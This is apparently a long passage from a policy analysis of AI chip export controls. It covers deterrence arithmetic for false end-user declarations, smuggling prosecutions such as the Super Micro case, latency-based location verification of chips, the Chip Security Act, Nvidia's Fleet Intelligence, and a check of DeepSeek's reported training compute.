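The last row is the most worrying for BIS, and even that row is optimistic, because it assumes that officials recover the $10 million gain. If the owners have already moved the money abroad, they can lose at most the $1 million left in the shell, so lying is profitable however likely they are to be caught. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country that imports the chips legally, then relabels them and ships them to China. The shell companies then disappear. Raising the maximum fine from twice the value of the sale to ten times would make no difference to such a company.

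The probability in the formula is the chance of punishment, which is also lower than the chance that someone notices a problem. Suppose that officials or competitors notice 30% of false declarations, investigators can prove half of those, and half of the guilty companies can be fined. The chance of punishment is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5%, which is below the 9.1% threshold, so lying would still be profitable.

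Repeated sales can work in BIS's favour. If each sale has a 5% chance of detection, a single false declaration is worth the risk. But if investigators who uncover one sale can trace the other, a company that lies twice has a 9.75% chance (1 − 0.95²), which is above the threshold, of losing the gains from both sales and paying both penalties. A large company with years of orders in its files faces this risk. A smuggler who uses a new shell company for each order can avoid it, unless investigators find the people behind the shells.

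The formula leaves out prison, which has no obvious dollar value. An executive who would accept a 5% risk of a fine for his employer might refuse a 5% risk of several years in jail for himself. He may also receive only a small bonus from a sale that earns the company millions. Prison probably deters someone who lives within reach of an American court much more than the company's fine does, but it does little to deter someone who can stay abroad.

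Few people, even among the signers, know the value of *p*. Companies may overestimate it after a well-publicised arrest and underestimate it after years without one. The model is most useful for showing which changes would matter. Higher fines deter established companies with assets to lose, while better detection also deters front companies if officials can seize the chips or arrest the owners.

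### The Super Micro case

In the largest known case, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment on 19 March 2026 against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The case began when documents for a series of server orders declared that the end user was a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment.

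Prosecutors allege that the real customers were in China. According to the Justice Department, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, then sent many of them to China in unmarked boxes. The department gives a value for the servers sent to China only for about three weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth were allegedly shipped there. Tom's Hardware reported in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* that Company-1 was based in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba. Alibaba denies receiving the banned hardware.

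As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team held up shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data centre space for all the servers. As in Gujarat, an audit is unreliable if the people under suspicion can influence who carries it out.

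When Super Micro's auditors visited in August 2025, they allegedly saw non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. The indictment says the group reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December, where Sun made false statements to an officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Surveillance cameras had filmed the preparations. It is unclear from the Justice Department's summary whether the audits, the inspection or something else first alerted investigators.

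The end-user documents, the leases and the machines on display agreed with one another, but none of them was independent evidence. An electricity bill might not have helped either, because Company-1 was supposedly storing the servers, and servers in storage use no power. But the storage was itself a warning sign, because an honest cloud company has little reason to leave new AI servers in a warehouse, where they earn nothing and lose value as faster ones come out. An auditor could also have picked a few machines at random and asked someone to switch them on.

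On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty under a plea deal to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The court will sentence him in September 2027. His plea doesn't prove the allegations against the other two. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported that Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the court had postponed his trial, but after Sun's plea Tom's Hardware gave the trial date as 2 November. Chang had not appeared in court by the time of Sun's plea.

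Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, as the company noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). It argues that the defendants deceived it and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Its independent directors opened an investigation, and in August the company announced that it had dismissed some sales, technical support and business development staff for breaking its rules. A grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies listed on US stock markets, have demanded documents.

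If the allegations are true, the company was both a victim of the false declarations and the seller that earned $2.5 billion from them. Its compliance staff had reason to stop the orders, but its sales staff had reason to believe the paperwork and could cite the declaration in support of the sales.

### The Texas ring

In the Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, shipped Nvidia H100s and H200s under false descriptions such as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reported that both had pleaded guilty to smuggling and illegal export, for offences committed between October 2024 and May 2025. The chips were worth $160 million, but officials seized some and stopped others from leaving the country.

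A customs officer can sometimes disprove a false description by opening a box. Hao Global's financial records also contradicted its image as an ordinary American dealer. The US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, said that Hao Global had virtually no assets and that more than $50 million in wire transfers had come from companies and individuals with ties to China. Some of the money came from a logistics company in Hong Kong. A supplier might have discovered the problem without inspecting any chips by asking where the money for such large orders came from.

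Ganjei called this the first conviction in a case of AI chip diversion. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. Prosecutors also announced the arrest of two people in New York and Virginia. They accuse the two of mislabelling chips for shipment to China and of having ties to the same Hong Kong company. Hsu's guilty plea does not settle the accusations against them.

Hao Global fits the last row of the deterrence table. A large fine would have had little effect on a company with almost no assets. The arrest, the prospect of prison and the seizure of the chips were more serious, but they were possible only because Hsu and some of the chips were still in the United States.

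### Singapore, Taiwan and Megaspeed

Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025, after evidence that smugglers had moved chips from Singapore to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, Transformer reported. To convict them, prosecutors presumably have to prove that the men lied to a supplier or another party about the chips. Fraud law gives a government a way to punish a false declaration even if its export rules don't match the American ones. The charges are allegations, and Transformer did not report an outcome.

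In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged several people with smuggling 74 AI servers into China. GZERO Media values the servers at roughly $40 million, or about $540,000 each. The group allegedly moved them with forklifts and shipping containers, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that such servers were too big to smuggle because some weigh several thousand pounds. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan had indicted nine people over Nvidia's B300 chips, which may be the same case. Neither outlet describes the declarations that accompanied the servers or what prompted the investigation.

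Officials have acted without a conviction in the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia's chips. Megaspeed joined Nvidia's partner programme for cloud companies in 2023, which gave it priority access to new products. It allegedly acquired servers that ended up with a technology company in Shanghai. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, according to Cyprus Mail. Huang has maintained that he did not believe it had.

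Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, after the Commerce Department raised questions about possible export violations. By early December 2026, the US government had added Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries to a trade blacklist. Neither step required anyone to prove in court that Megaspeed had lied. Officials and suppliers can therefore stop further sales quickly, but the blacklisting doesn't show whether any particular declaration was false.

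In October 2026 American prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, according to Constantin. At the end of November the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped the servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia a year earlier. Gigabyte's shipping records could show who first bought the servers, but not who moved them afterwards or whether the buyer had intended to keep them.

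### Nvidia's own checks

Nvidia can demand certifications and site inspections that a government would struggle to get, because its buyers want more chips. A buyer that refuses can lose its place in the queue. This threat works even in countries where American officials can't make arrests.

The checks are weak because of who carries them out. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often left them to local salespeople, who had an incentive to sell. A salesperson who reports an empty rack may lose a customer and a bonus, and has to admit that an earlier sale was a mistake. GZERO Media also cites a New York Times report that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. Even an honest inspector who hopes to find no problems may stop looking too soon.

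Nvidia denies knowing about the Super Micro scheme. It says it takes compliance seriously and provides no service or support for diverted systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. Smuggled servers are harder to use without support, but a buyer with skilled engineers may manage.

Huang had earlier told lawmakers that Nvidia's customers "monitor themselves very carefully" because they know that diversion is illegal. After the Super Micro indictment, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren disputed this in a letter that called his statements, and others by Nvidia executives, "materially false or misleading". The letter is only an accusation, but self-monitoring is hard to defend as a general safeguard when the customer may be the company doing the smuggling.

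Responsibility inside Nvidia came up again in December 2026, when members of Congress interviewed Huang and Tim Teter, the company's top lawyer. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of export compliance, but that Teter had said he wasn't really in charge of it. Huang's prepared testimony for the Senate described a team that works on keeping the technology away from bad actors. Both accounts could be true, since a company can have a compliance team without a leader senior enough to overrule the sales department.

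Nvidia announced changes on 30 November, just before the interviews. It plans to continue visiting customers' sites, to require some foreign cloud companies to run software that can check where their chips are, and to appoint a chief compliance officer. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, the officer was originally going to report to a committee of the board. A week later, Nvidia decided that the officer would report to Huang as well as the board. John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, called the role "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive".

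That may be too pessimistic, since a compliance chief with access to the board has some protection against a chief executive who wants a sale to go ahead. The appointment will matter most if it changes who inspects customers and how Nvidia pays those inspectors. Site visits would be more credible if the inspectors worked for the compliance chief, earned nothing from sales and could stop the next delivery.

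Nvidia has also told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to GZERO Media. A halt doesn't depend on declarations, so nobody can get around it by lying about who will use the servers. But it affects every customer in those countries, including the honest ones.

### How much can BIS inspect?

The Export Control Reform Act allows BIS to inspect buyers before it grants a licence and again after the goods arrive. BIS can also seize goods, carry out undercover investigations and examine exporters' records. But Transformer describes its resources as "extremely constrained" and argues that this has made it almost impossible to crack down on smuggling.

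The earlier example gives a rough idea of how many inspections BIS would need. If inspections are the only way to catch a false declaration, and each one exposes a lie half the time, BIS must inspect more than 18% of sales for the chance of detection to exceed 9.1%. If skilled smugglers can fool nine inspectors out of ten, the share rises to more than 90%. Improving inspections can therefore help more than adding them. For example, testing whether servers work might expose a fraud that ten inspections without that test would miss.

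BIS can also choose which buyers to visit. A new company that orders hundreds of millions of dollars of servers deserves a visit before a university that buys two. Smugglers can learn which buyers attract attention and split their orders among less suspicious companies, but some random visits would make that riskier.

### Paying insiders to report

A smuggling operation on the scale alleged in the Super Micro case needs warehouse workers, drivers, clerks and accountants. Many of them may know the paperwork is false, and any who do could tell officials. If 20 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18%, about twice the threshold in the example.

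The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act aims to raise that chance by paying for information. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that a whistleblower whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected. Republican Senator Mike Rounds introduced the bill, with Democrat Mark Warner as co-sponsor. The Senate passed it in May 2026, and it then needed House approval.

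If BIS collected the full $100 million in the earlier example, the award would be $10 million to $30 million. A clerk who exposed the lie could therefore earn at least as much as the company had gained from it. It would be dangerous for the company to share the secret with anyone, and expensive to keep everyone who knew it quiet. Employers could not sack or harass staff for lawful reports, and BIS would have to keep whistleblowers' identities confidential.

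The bill would also give BIS 120 days to set up a secure website for reports and 60 days to open a formal investigation after receiving a credible report. BIS would have to update the whistleblower every 30 days. These deadlines would stop BIS from ignoring an inconvenient tip, but they could also overwhelm a small staff, especially if large rewards attracted speculative claims from competitors and former employees. BIS would pay the awards from a fund financed by fines, so the scheme might cost taxpayers little, but BIS would still need investigators to assess the tips.

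Rewards would work least well against front companies, because the size of a reward depends on the fines BIS collects. If a shell company has only $1 million to pay, the award would be between $100,000 and $300,000. If the shell has vanished, there may be no award. A worker in Malaysia or Taiwan might also doubt that an American ban on retaliation would protect him from a local employer or a criminal gang. The bill should help most with large American companies, where staff know the law and the employer can pay. In the Super Micro case, for instance, the compliance team might have been able to go to BIS when managers allegedly overrode its concerns.

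### Why the cases don't reveal the rate of lying

Rounds' office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. These figures suggest that smuggling is a large business, but they can't be used to calculate the rate of false declarations, because nobody knows how many went undetected.

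GZERO Media counts roughly six American prosecutions for chip smuggling. That would imply about 12 smuggling operations in total if investigators catch half of them, or about 120 if they catch one in twenty. A rise in prosecutions could mean that more people are smuggling or that officials are getting better at finding them.

The cases that officials find are also unlikely to be typical. Huge orders attract attention, and an operation with many participants is more likely to be exposed by a leak. Smaller or more careful smugglers may be under-represented, as may data centres that sign false statements about remote customers without moving any chips. Smuggling cases can also range from hundreds of false documents to a single broken promise.

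BIS could estimate the rate by inspecting a random sample of chip buyers, as the Danish tax authority did with taxpayers. BIS inspectors would have to check that the servers were real and working, and ask who was using them. Otherwise the estimate would miss the buyers who lied most convincingly.

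## Checking where a declared chip is

If a buyer declares that its chips are in Malaysia, an inspector can go and look, but BIS can't make many visits. A computer can test the declaration remotely by timing how long a chip takes to answer a message.

### How a delay limits the distance

Suppose a cloud company declares that it keeps a thousand chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The checker runs a "landmark server" at a known place, such as Singapore. The server sends a random number to one of the chips, which signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature. The number is different every time, so the company can't prepare an answer in advance or reuse an old one.

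Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 km a second. If the answer arrives after *t* seconds, the chip's distance from the server in kilometres is at most

200,000 × *t* ÷ 2.

A chip that answers in 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer, even over a straight cable.

Cables bend, and network equipment and signing add delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. A dishonest operator can add more delay to make a chip look further away. The operator can't speed up light in a fibre, but could replace some of the fibre with radio links, which carry signals at almost 300,000 km a second. A cautious checker would therefore use that speed, which raises the limit for a 10-millisecond answer to 1,500 km and still leaves Shenzhen out of range.

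Each extra millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the limit for fibre, so the method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China. Even a server in the city would have to receive a reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a chip on the Chinese side, and a slow signature could use up that time. Adding servers in other directions helps, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

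*The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation that argues for tracking, says that such checks have a median error of about 60 miles (100 km) and that this is accurate enough to identify the country almost perfectly. That is plausible for Johor, but half of all estimates have larger errors, and in Hanoi a slightly larger error could put the chip in the wrong country.

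*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the delay method, acknowledges that GPS is much more precise. But GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which machines sold together keep confirming that they can reach one another. To avoid raising an alarm, a smuggler would have to move the whole group. But smugglers do sometimes move large groups of servers, and this check can't show where the group has gone.

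### What a signed answer proves

The chip's signature is a form of hardware attestation. Each secret key has a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to produce one. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the key needed for location checks.

A valid answer within 10 milliseconds proves that the key was within about 1,000 km of the server at that moment. If the key has never left the chip, the chip was there too. A smuggler can't get round this by leaving a small computer in Johor to forward messages to a chip in Shenzhen, because forwarding them would take too long. But if the small computer had a copy of the key, it could answer by itself while the chip worked in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that people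 with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose recognising chips by their hardware "fingerprints" instead, which worked up to 100% of the time in small-scale tests.

Since each chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to extract the keys one by one. This would make smuggling more expensive, but at the prices sellers have asked for H200s in mainland China, a smuggler could spend thousands of dollars extracting each key and still make a profit.

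A correct response also doesn't reveal who is using the chip, because a chip in Johor gives the same response when it is rented out. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user and its use as three separate things to verify. Checking what a chip computes requires other methods.

Chips that never respond are the hardest to interpret. Such a chip may be broken, still in its box, or running in a Shenzhen data centre with no outside connection. If 950 of the thousand chips respond, the checker doesn't know where the other 50 are, but does know which serial numbers to ask about. A rule could give the company two weeks to connect those chips or show them to an inspector. Without a deadline, the company could simply claim they were in storage.

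### A sworn statement, a visit or a signal

A government that wants owners to account for their chips could ask for a sworn statement, send inspectors or use the signal check.

| Method | Evidence of location | How a dishonest owner could defeat it | When it could reveal that a chip has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | The owner's word | Lie | When an insider or outsider contradicts the owner |
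| Physical inspection | Machines that the inspector sees and tests | Display replicas, or bring in machines from another site | At the next visit |
| Signal check | A signed answer and its delay | Copy the key, or keep the chip offline and invent an excuse | Within a day, if the server checks daily |

Frequent checks matter because smugglers can empty a data centre in days. If inspectors visit once a year and a chip leaves at a random time between visits, it will be missing for six months on average before anyone can notice. A daily signal check would show by the next day that the chip had stopped responding, although someone would still have to find out why.

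In a September 2026 report, CSET, the Georgetown research centre, compared five types of method for checking a chip's location: physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software, and technical ways of locating a chip, including GPS and the signal check. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of the report's three researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and the signal check met all four criteria. CSET did not include sworn statements, and a statement on its own would presumably not be verifiable.

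CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what the two methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the signal check in any scenario. With so many scenarios, the result is unlikely to depend on one choice of prices, but it could still depend on an assumption that all of them share. If smugglers learned to copy keys cheaply, the signal check could become much less effective. Feldgoise said that the signal check has serious limitations and recommended physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

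Estimates of the signal check's cost vary widely. *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that setting up a software-only system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. According to Transformer, IAPS estimated that a network would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, which comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The two estimates can't be for networks of the same size. The real cost might be closer to the lower estimate, since a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used existing servers in Google's cloud.

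Even the highest figure, $12.5 million a year, is $12.50 per chip when spread over a million chips, which is small compared with the price of a chip. If an inspection costs $10,000, an invented but plausible figure, one visit to a site with a thousand chips costs $10 per chip, slightly less than a year of signal checks. But monthly visits would cost $120 per chip a year, and a single visit to a site with 50 chips would cost $200 per chip. The signal check can be repeated every day, at both small and large sites, for little extra money.

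A sworn statement is cheaper than either method and can cover things they miss, such as who rents the chips. It is also useful alongside the signal check. Suppose the company in Johor has to swear to a list of its chips' serial numbers and locations. If the signal check then places a listed chip in Shenzhen, prosecutors have both the chip's location and a signed statement that contradicts it.

### The Chip Security Act

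Congress may soon require location checks. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored a matching bill in the House. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location checks.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), a blogger who stresses that she has no legal experience, quotes the bill's main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has illegally gone to a country of concern. It could be software,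 firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the department would choose which kinds to accept.

According to Infobae, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, companies could comply with the bill through site inspections, sworn statements or signal checks. Accepting sworn statements would make the bill another rule that depends on declarations. But the definition Rehman quotes covers technical and physical mechanisms, and an owner's unsupported word seems unlikely to allow reliable verification. A statement would therefore probably count only if the Commerce Department interpreted the bill generously. The department would have some freedom to do so, because the bill requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable".

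Rehman mainly criticizes the bill for mentioning "periodic" on-site audits without requiring them to be random or unannounced. An owner who knows the date can bring in missing machines or prepare replicas, as prosecutors say happened before an inspection in the Super Micro case. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring surprise visits.

The bill also refers to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. Read literally, this wording could stop the department from requiring a better method developed later, such as hardware fingerprints. But the bill would order a study of further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It would also require chipmakers to report credible information about possible diversion, so a company that noticed one of its chips responding from China would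 have to report it.

The committee's wording covers chips that companies export or transfer once the duty begins, but it doesn't clearly cover chips already abroad that stay where they are. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a firmware update could make those chips traceable too. But smugglers would have strong reason not to install it, even if honest owners did.

By November 2026 the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to keep the Chip Security Act in the final package. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the text had changed little. Congress had neither released nor passed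 the final package by 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### What Fleet Intelligence can and can't see

Nvidia already sells a tool that can do some of this. In December 2025, people familiar with the technology described an optional software update that estimated a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. TRT World reported that the update would come first to Blackwell chips. The tool became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence.

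NVIDIA (2026) presents it mainly as a way to manage large numbers of chips. A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers. The agent collects data on temperature, power, faults and workload and sends them to a cloud service, where the customer can view all its chips on one screen. It can also use hardware attestation to check the integrity of a chip's firmware. Nvidia has published the agent's code so customers can examine it.

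Customers could at first choose whether to use Fleet Intelligence. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, argued that this made it a poor defence against smuggling, since an operator with something to hide could decline. In November 2026 Nvidia began to require cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, which brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Under its changes of 30 November, Nvidia will also require the tool at some foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI, which would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips during Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool already covered more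 than 100,000 chips.

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 alone, so 100,000 is a modest number. Those 100,000 chips are also likely to be among the least suspicious in the world, since most of their owners presumably enrolled voluntarily. Making neoclouds enrol will help with companies that Nvidia deals with as cloud customers, but it won't reach a shell company that buys servers from a distributor and disappears.

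The tool also works less well on older chips. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but offers cryptographic attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100 demonstration suggests that this is a limit of the product, not the hardware. Without a signature from the chip, the tool has to rely on data that a dishonest customer could tamper with, because the customer controls the machine.

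It is unclear how much Nvidia itself can see. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes a TechCrunch report that the tool "does not provide data directly to Nvidia" and can't identify smuggled stock by itself. But Nvidia describes the agent as streaming data to a "fully managed" cloud service, which TecnoAndroid says Nvidia runs directly. The accounts are consistent if Nvidia hosts the data but doesn't routinely look at each customer's records. Tom's Hardware similarly reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

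If customers decide what Nvidia and the government see, the tool works like a well-documented declaration. An operator in Johor could show auditors a screen listing 950 chips and leave out the 50 it had sold. To notice the gap, Nvidia or BIS would have to compare the screen with sales records. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will start or how the audits will verify location, so it is too early to know whether anyone will make that comparison.

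### Objections from chipmakers and China

Chipmakers have argued that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act because it considered the requirements untested and potentially impossible to meet. In July 2025 the association and other industry groups had called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before any legislation. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, also concluded that the proposal was not yet viable.

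The technical objection has since weakened. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but that they "never put anything in writing", according to Infobae's Spanish translation of his account. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But its announcement of 30 November makes it hard to argue that verifying a chip's location is impossible. The industry can still reasonably argue that checking 100,000 chips with cooperative owners is much easier than checking every chip sold abroad.

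The timetable has also become easier to meet, as the committee's version of the bill allows a year instead of the original 180 days. Critics considered 180 days unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. If the chips already contain the necessary keys, the work is mostly software, and Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that a systematic rollout could take as little as six months. Building a reliable network of servers and deciding what to do about chips that don't respond might take longer than writing the software.

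R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that a tracking system gives hackers a new target, and that putting the Act in the defence bill has prevented a proper debate. The hacking risk depends on the design. A chip that only signs a random number doesn't have to reveal its workload or accept commands. An agent that collects detailed data from every server, or a central database of where the world's AI chips are, would be a more attractive target.

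China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could serve as back doors, hidden ways for the United States to get into Chinese systems. Nvidia denies that its chips contain back doors or kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The company has also worried that foreign customers will lose trust in tracked products. Customers who do could turn to Huawei, although Transformer reported in 2025 that Chinese chips remained far behind.

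Supporters reply that the signal check needs neither a back door nor a kill switch. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The provision it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, so a company could still add one voluntarily. Fleet Intelligence can't disable chips either, according to Jacobs, and customers can read the agent's code. That should reassure them about the agent, but not necessarily about the chip's firmware, where a back door would be harder to find.

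Foreign buyers may also worry about what Congress will do next. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. That would give the United States far more leverage over smuggled chips, which it could locate but not switch off under the current bill. The law would also give China a much stronger reason to object.

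## What AI developers say about their chips and training compute

A location check can show that a chip is in Johor, but not what it is computing. The developer training a model on the chip knows what it is computing, how many other chips are involved, and how long they run. Governments have started to ask developers for some of this information, mainly the training compute (total FLOP) used for a model.

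### What the law makes developers report

The European Union requires developers to report the most. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Act presumes that such a model could pose risks to society as a whole. The developer must do this within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will. Most developers should know well ahead because, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), large training runs take months of planning and need reserved hardware, and leading companies probably track their computing meticulously to control costs.

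Developers of smaller general-purpose models must also record what computing resources they used and how long training took, and give these records to the Commission's AI Office if it asks. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The maximum fine for supplying incorrect or misleading information is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to keep these records unless the Act classes the model as a systemic risk.

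California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have to work out their training compute to know whether the law applies, but they don't have to report it. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from these models and how the developer manages them. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that lied about how many chips it used would probably not break this ban unless the lie also concealed a catastrophic risk.

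New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 banned large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in the documents it required. The state has since rewritten much of the Act to resemble California's law.

None of the three laws expressly requires a developer to name its chips. The EU's comes closest, since "computing resources" could include them. The Commission's guidelines let a developer estimate its FLOP either from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Only the second method would require a developer to record its chips. A 2023 US executive order went further by requiring companies to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

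### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips

Most public statements about training chips are voluntary. The best known comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the company trained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, for China after the first American export controls. BIS restricted the H800 too in 2023. The claim attracted attention because V3 matched leading American models in DeepSeek's own tests, at a stated cost of only $5.6 million in chip rental.

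DeepSeek gave enough figures for anyone to test whether the claim is plausible:

| What DeepSeek reported | Figure | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | Yes, from the published model |
| Training data | 14.8 trillion tokens | No |
| Main stage of training | 2.664 million chip-hours | No |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | The generation of chip, but not the number or the exact model |

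V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, but it uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). During training, each active parameter takes about six operations per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The total is therefore

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is a third of the EU threshold. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

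The 2.664 million chip-hours come to about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (9.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

An H800 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, the same as an H100, and twice as many at 8 bits. DeepSeek used 8-bit operations for much of the work. The implied speed of 340 trillion is 35% of the 16-bit maximum and 17% of the 8-bit maximum, which is believable for a large training run. The reported duration of less than two months is also consistent, since 2,048 chips would take 54 days to run for that many chip-hours.

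This kind of arithmetic can expose a large understatement but not a moderate one. Even at the full 8-bit speed, the run would have taken about 460,000 chip-hours, so any lower figure would have been impossible. But if DeepSeek had secretly used twice as many tokens in the same number of chip-hours, each chip would have needed to do about 690 trillion operations a second, still only 35% of the 8-bit maximum. The total also doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek used, since 4,096 chips would do the same work in 27 days.

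The claim covers only one training run. DeepSeek stated that its cost figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. If that earlier work had taken five times as many chip-hours on thousands of other chips, the claim about V3 would still be true. Commentators who treated $5.6 million as the whole cost of developing V3 went beyond what DeepSeek had claimed.

### What critics and DeepSeek said next

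In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. He gave no evidence. Even if he was right, DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and used the other chips for something else.

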